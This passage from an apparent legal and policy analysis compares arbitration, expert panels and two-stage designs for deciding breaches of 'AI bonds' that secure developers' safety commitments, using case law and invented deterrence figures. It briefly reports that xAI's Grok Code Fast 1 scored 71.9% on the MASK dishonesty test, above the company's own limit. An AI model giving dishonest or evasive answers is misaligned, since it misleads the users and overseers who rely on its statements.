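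The same situation could easily arise with AI bonds. If two developers had made the same promise about outside testing, an adjudicator hearing a victims' fund's claim against one might accept a nomination from the other in a separate case. The bond should require adjudicators to disclose such appointments, along with any research funding, free access to models, shares, job offers and close personal ties. It should also specify which of these disqualify a candidate, so that the beneficiary doesn't have to prove bias in court.

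Even full disclosure helps only a party that can use it. FINRA sends investors each candidate's employment history and a list of their earlier cases, from which investors could in principle work out who tends to favour the industry, but the firms are still better at choosing arbitrators who suit them. A victims' fund with one claim and no specialist lawyer would probably be at the same disadvantage as those investors, and would gain more from random selection than from more information about each candidate.

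## Which forum suits which part of the decision, and can they be combined?

Careful selection can make adjudicators fairer, but it can't give a testing laboratory the power to question witnesses or make a tribunal fast. The table compares the three forums under ordinary bond terms. Drafters can change some of these features, most easily openness, by writing different terms.

| | Institutional arbitration | Expert determination | Standing technical panel |
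|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two years at the ICC | Weeks if both sides accept the result, years if they fight over the expert's authority | About three months in construction |
| Technical skill | Varies; tribunals often rely on expert witnesses | High, within one field | High, and members already know the developer's methods |
| Settling what a commitment means | Strong | Weak, unless the expert is a lawyer | Fair, if one member is a lawyer |
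| Hearing witnesses | Strong | Weak | Limited by short deadlines |
| Review of mistakes | Courts check the procedure, rarely the result | Very limited in England; Delaware judges correct legal errors | Arbitrators can usually decide the dispute afresh |
| Enforcement abroad | New York Convention | Claim for breach of contract | Claim for breach of contract |
| Openness | Private hearings; publication depends on the rules and the parties | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
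| Exposure to repeat-player effects | Well documented in some American arbitration, little studied at the ICC | Little studied, but many AI evaluators depend on developers | Probably high, because members meet the developer regularly |

One forum has the most reliable technical skill and another is best at handling witnesses and interpreting wording, which is a good reason to divide a finding of breach between them.

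### Matching the questions to the forums

A finding of breach involves four questions, and the easiest to assign is what a measurement shows. A laboratory should answer it, because running a benchmark requires technical skill but not witnesses, and a tribunal would have to hire a laboratory anyway.

A tribunal should decide what the commitment means, because both sides need to argue about the wording and other developers need a reasoned ruling they can read. English law gives another reason not to leave this question to an expert. In *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011), in the Court of Appeal, Lord Neuberger saw "a powerful argument" that courts can correct an expert's mistake of law even if the contract makes the decision final, but Lord Justice Thomas preferred to leave the point open. A developer could therefore spend a long time litigating whether it may challenge an expert's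 reading of its safety framework.

The line between measuring and interpreting isn't always obvious. Thomas quoted a distinction between ambiguous and imprecise terms from an earlier judgment by Lord Justice Hoffmann. An ambiguous term has a correct meaning, and an adjudicator who applies the wrong one exceeds the authority the parties gave. When a term is imprecise, the parties have left the adjudicator to judge whether particular facts fit it. Whether "dishonesty rate" means a test score or an underlying tendency is an ambiguity, so it belongs to the tribunal. Whether a particular evasive answer counts as a lie is closer to imprecision, so the laboratory can judge it.

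The right forum for deciding what happened depends on the evidence. A panel that knows the developer's systems can read the release logs and establish when the testers last used the model. If witnesses contradict each other about what the testers agreed to, a tribunal should hear them.

Setting the amount of the forfeiture should require as little judgment as possible. If the bond contains a formula, the tribunal only has to apply it. If the forfeiture increases with the seriousness of the breach, the tribunal should still set the amount, because it will have heard why the breach occurred and can explain the figure in its award.

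### How much would each forum deter?

A developer that is thinking of breaking its promise will care about how much it can expect to lose. A simple model is

expected loss = bond × chance of detection × chance of a correct finding × chance of collection / (1 + discount rate)^years.

The following figures are invented. The bond is $500 million, the chance of detection is 0.6 and the discount rate is 8% a year. Arbitrators recognise more breaches than experts do, and the winner of an arbitration is more likely to collect, but arbitration takes two years and expert determination takes three months.

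| | Correct finding | Collection | Delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration, no escrow | 0.8 | 0.95 | 2 years | $195.5 million |
| Expert determination, no escrow | 0.7 | 0.75 | 3 months | $154.5 million |
| Arbitration, full escrow | 0.8 | 1 | 2 years | $205.8 million |
| Expert determination, full escrow | 0.7 | 1 | 3 months | $206.0 million |

Without escrow, arbitration deters more, mainly because the money is more likely to be collected. With escrow, expert determination deters about as much as arbitration, because its speed offsets its additional mistakes. The two come out this close only because of the particular figures used, but the result suggests that the choice of forum matters much less once the money is in escrow.

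The 0.7 also averages over questions experts answer well and questions they answer badly. On a simple measurement, a laboratory should be at least as accurate as a tribunal. If the laboratory's chance of a correct finding were 0.8, the expected loss with full escrow would rise to about $235 million.

Better detection would help in either forum. Raising the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.7 would add about $34 million to the expected loss with full escrow. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* credits a watchdog, AI Lab Watch, with pointing out the Grok Code Fast 1 violation, which was visible in xAI's own documents. If xAI had not published the score, probably nobody outside the company would have noticed.

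The model's most serious omission is wrongful forfeiture. A bond rewards a developer for keeping its promise only to the extent that keeping it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a developer that kept its promise has a 10% chance of facing a mistaken claim, and that a tribunal would wrongly uphold 10% of such claims and an expert 20%. With full escrow, the developer would expect to lose $4.3 million under arbitration and $9.8 million under expert determination. Subtracting these losses breaks the tie in arbitration's favour by about $5 million. The losses could matter even more before anyone signs, because a careful developer may refuse to post a bond that it expects to cost nearly $10 million even if it keeps its promise.

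The model also assumes that the developer benefits from delay, which depends on who earns the interest on the escrow. If the developer receives the interest while the case continues, the table is correct. If the interest accumulates in escrow at 4% a year and goes to the winner, the expected loss is about $223 million under arbitration and $208 million under expert determination. The winner should get the interest, since this removes much of the reward for stalling.

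Even a well-designed bond won't deter a developer that has more to gain than to lose. If an early release were worth $250 million, the bond would have to be a little over $600 million to deter it.

### A panel first, then a tribunal

A two-stage design would use each forum for the questions it suits best. The beneficiary sends a notice of claim to the developer, the panel and the bank, and the bank freezes the deposit. The panel then has three months to answer a fixed list of questions about measurements and records, such as the released model's score on a named version of a benchmark. Its answers bind both sides unless there was fraud or manifest error.

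Meanwhile, the parties form the tribunal so it can begin as soon as the panel reports. The tribunal hears any witnesses, decides what the commitment means, sets the forfeiture and publishes its award. The bank then pays. If the panel's answers rule out a breach on every plausible reading of the commitment, the tribunal can dismiss the claim early and release the money.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tribunal needs only 12 months after the panel reports, because it no longer has to hear rival technical experts. If each body is right 90% of the time and a finding of breach requires both to be right, the chance of a correct finding is 81%. The expected loss with full escrow is then about $221 million, somewhat more than with either forum alone.

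The Delaware court in *Georgia Security* chose to have the legal claims decided before the accountant's calculation, which prevents the accountant from calculating the wrong thing. For an AI bond, though, it seems better to measure first, while the model and the records are still available.

The panel can avoid most wasted work by reporting raw results instead of a single dishonesty rate. It would certify how many answers were lies, how many were honest and how many were evasive, with a margin of error. The tribunal could then apply whichever definition of dishonesty it adopted without ordering another test.

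### Two xAI disputes

The panel could settle a claim over Grok Code Fast 1 fairly quickly. xAI itself reported a score of 71.9% on the MASK test, far above its limit, so the panel would mainly have to confirm the result on the released version. It would also need to know which set-up to test. xAI designed the model to work inside software that lets it read and edit a customer's files, but ran MASK without that software. If the bond did not specify a set-up, the panel should report the scores with and without the software.

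The tribunal would then decide whether the limit applied to a coding model and whether xAI could rely on an exception it had never announced. If the claim had been filed when the model was released in August 2025, the 15-month timetable would have produced an award in November 2026, eight months sooner than the median ICC case, which takes 23 months. In a dispute over Grok 4.1's 49% result, the panel's margin of error would matter far more, but the tribunal would still have to interpret the limit.

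xAI also faced a complaint about a deadline. In a draft of its framework, xAI (2025) planned to "release an updated version of this policy within three months". Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported on May 14 that, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, the company had missed a deadline of May 10. But the draft's file name includes the date February 20, and three months from then would be May 20. The framework that xAI (2025) eventually published has an August 20 date, so it was late on either count. A claim filed in mid-May, however, might have been premature.

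A panel would have nothing to measure in this dispute, so the bond should let the beneficiary go straight to the tribunal. The tribunal would have to decide when the three months began and whether the plan was a promise. The plan probably wasn't a promise, since companies often announce plans without promising to carry them out. A drafter could turn the sentence into a usable trigger by naming a date. The forfeiture should be small, because publishing a policy late is usually much less serious than releasing an unsafe model.

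### Fights over which body decides

Dividing the decision gives the losing side something new to argue about. Hengeler Mueller's *Navigating Expert Determination Clauses in Post-M&A Disputes* describes how claimants in disputes over company sales face a risk either way. If they start arbitration before the expert has finished, the tribunal might dismiss the claim as premature. If they go to the expert first, the tribunal might later reject any part of the decision that fell outside the expert's field.

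The dispute over the video-game company in *Stillfront* shows how long the delay can be. The contract gave an accounting firm 30 days to decide. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (2026), the seller sued in October 2021, arguing that an accountant couldn't rule on bad faith. After a judge rejected that argument, the parties engaged the firm in November 2022. The firm ruled in March 2024, and the appeal ended in February 2026. If a fight over authority added two years to the two-stage design, the expected loss would fall from $221 million to about $189 million, less than with either forum alone.

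Letting the panel decide the limits of its own authority would not prevent such a fight in England. The contract in *Barclays* gave an accountant that power and made the accountant's decision final. The Court of Appeal held that a court still makes the final decision on those limits, and that it can rule before the expert does if there is a real dispute and doing so would be just and convenient.

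The judges also refused to read the accountant's authority broadly. When businesses agree to arbitrate, English courts presume that they want one forum for all their disputes. Businesses that send some disputes to an expert and the rest elsewhere have chosen two forums, so the presumption doesn't broaden the expert's authority. The bond should therefore let the tribunal decide which questions the panel may answer, under an arbitration clause that covers everything not expressly assigned to the panel. A sole arbitrator could rule on urgent questions about the panel's authority until the full tribunal is in place.

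In *Barclays*, the managing partner had to allocate the profits before the accountant could act, but the managing partner had not done so. If a bond similarly allowed a claim only after the developer had reported a test score, the developer could block the claim by reporting nothing. The panel's three months should therefore begin with the beneficiary's notice.

### Clauses that contradict each other

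A broad expert clause can undo the division of work between an expert and another forum. In *Dandara South East Ltd v Medway Preservation Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2024), a contract for the sale of building land sent "any dispute or difference" to an expert, but another clause gave the English courts exclusive jurisdiction. The buyer claimed to have ended the contract and went to court to recover its deposit. The judge paused the case so that an expert could decide it, and limited the courts' role largely to enforcing the expert's decision. The judge reasoned that a narrower reading of the expert clause would very probably cause preliminary disputes about its scope.

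The buyer also argued that an expert could not resolve complicated facts about ground conditions in 30 working days. The judge was unconvinced, partly because parties to construction contracts regularly agree to quick decisions on such facts. If a bond's drafters copied this clause and added an arbitration clause, a laboratory might end up deciding what a safety commitment meant. The drafters should instead list the panel's questions and avoid the words "any dispute".

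Documents the parties sign later can cause trouble too. The building contract in the Irish High Court's *K&J Townmore Construction Limited v Kildare and Wicklow Education and Training Board* (2019) provided for arbitration. When disputes arose, the builder and the public education board signed terms of engagement with an expert and agreed to treat the expert's decisions as binding. The board later tried to withdraw. It didn't pay about €2.95 million in invoices based on the expert's decisions, and when the builder sued, the board asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration.

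The judge refused, because the expert's terms had replaced the arbitration clause for those disputes. That ruling came more than 16 months after the invoices and settled only which forum applied, so the builder still had to pursue its claim for the money. The engagement letters for a bond panel should state that the bond's arbitration clause remains in force and prevails over the letters.

Leaving the type of forum unstated is also risky. In *Kevin Sapp v. Industrial Action Services LLC* (Ambro, 2023), the contract did not say whether the accounting firm's task was arbitration or expert determination. A US federal appeals court had to infer that it was expert determination from the narrow task, the 30-day deadline and the lack of procedures for legal argument. Morris James (2026) describes a Delaware dispute over whether a drug company had reached a milestone, an event much like a bond's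 trigger. The clause on who should decide seemed at first glance to contradict itself.

Wachtell Lipton recommend stating whether the decision-maker is an expert or an arbitrator, who rules on the limits of its authority, which terms it may interpret and what remedies it may grant. A bond should specify these points separately for the panel and the tribunal. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Use of expert determination mechanisms*, experts generally don't have to give detailed reasons and usually can't award costs unless the contract provides for it. The bond should therefore require the panel to give reasons and allow either the panel or the tribunal to award the panel's costs.

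### When the findings conflict

The panel might conclude from the logs that the testers had finished before the release, and an employee might then tell the tribunal that the developer had altered the logs. If the panel's finding were completely final, the tribunal would have to base its award on something it believed to be false. The bond should let the tribunal return a question to the panel, but only if there is evidence of fraud, or important new evidence that the claimant could not have obtained earlier. Without these limits, the loser could reopen every measurement. The panel should have 30 days to reply.

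Both sides will also have two bodies they can accuse of bias. The *Stillfront* contract required an accounting firm with no material relationship with the buyer, the seller's representative or the company sold, but this requirement did not mention their lawyers. After losing, the seller's representative challenged the award because of undisclosed ties between the firm and the buyer's lawyers. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the challenge, but the bond could avoid a similar one by requiring disclosure of ties to the parties' law firms as well.

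### When one forum is enough

Using two bodies is too expensive for a small bond. If a $2 million bond depends on a test score, a laboratory's certificate should normally be enough, with a sole arbitrator available if the loser refuses to pay. If the trigger is an event that needs no technical measurement, such as releasing a model before the testers deliver their report, arbitration can handle the whole dispute. The two-stage design is most useful for a bond of $50 million or more that depends on both a difficult measurement and wording that no tribunal has yet interpreted.
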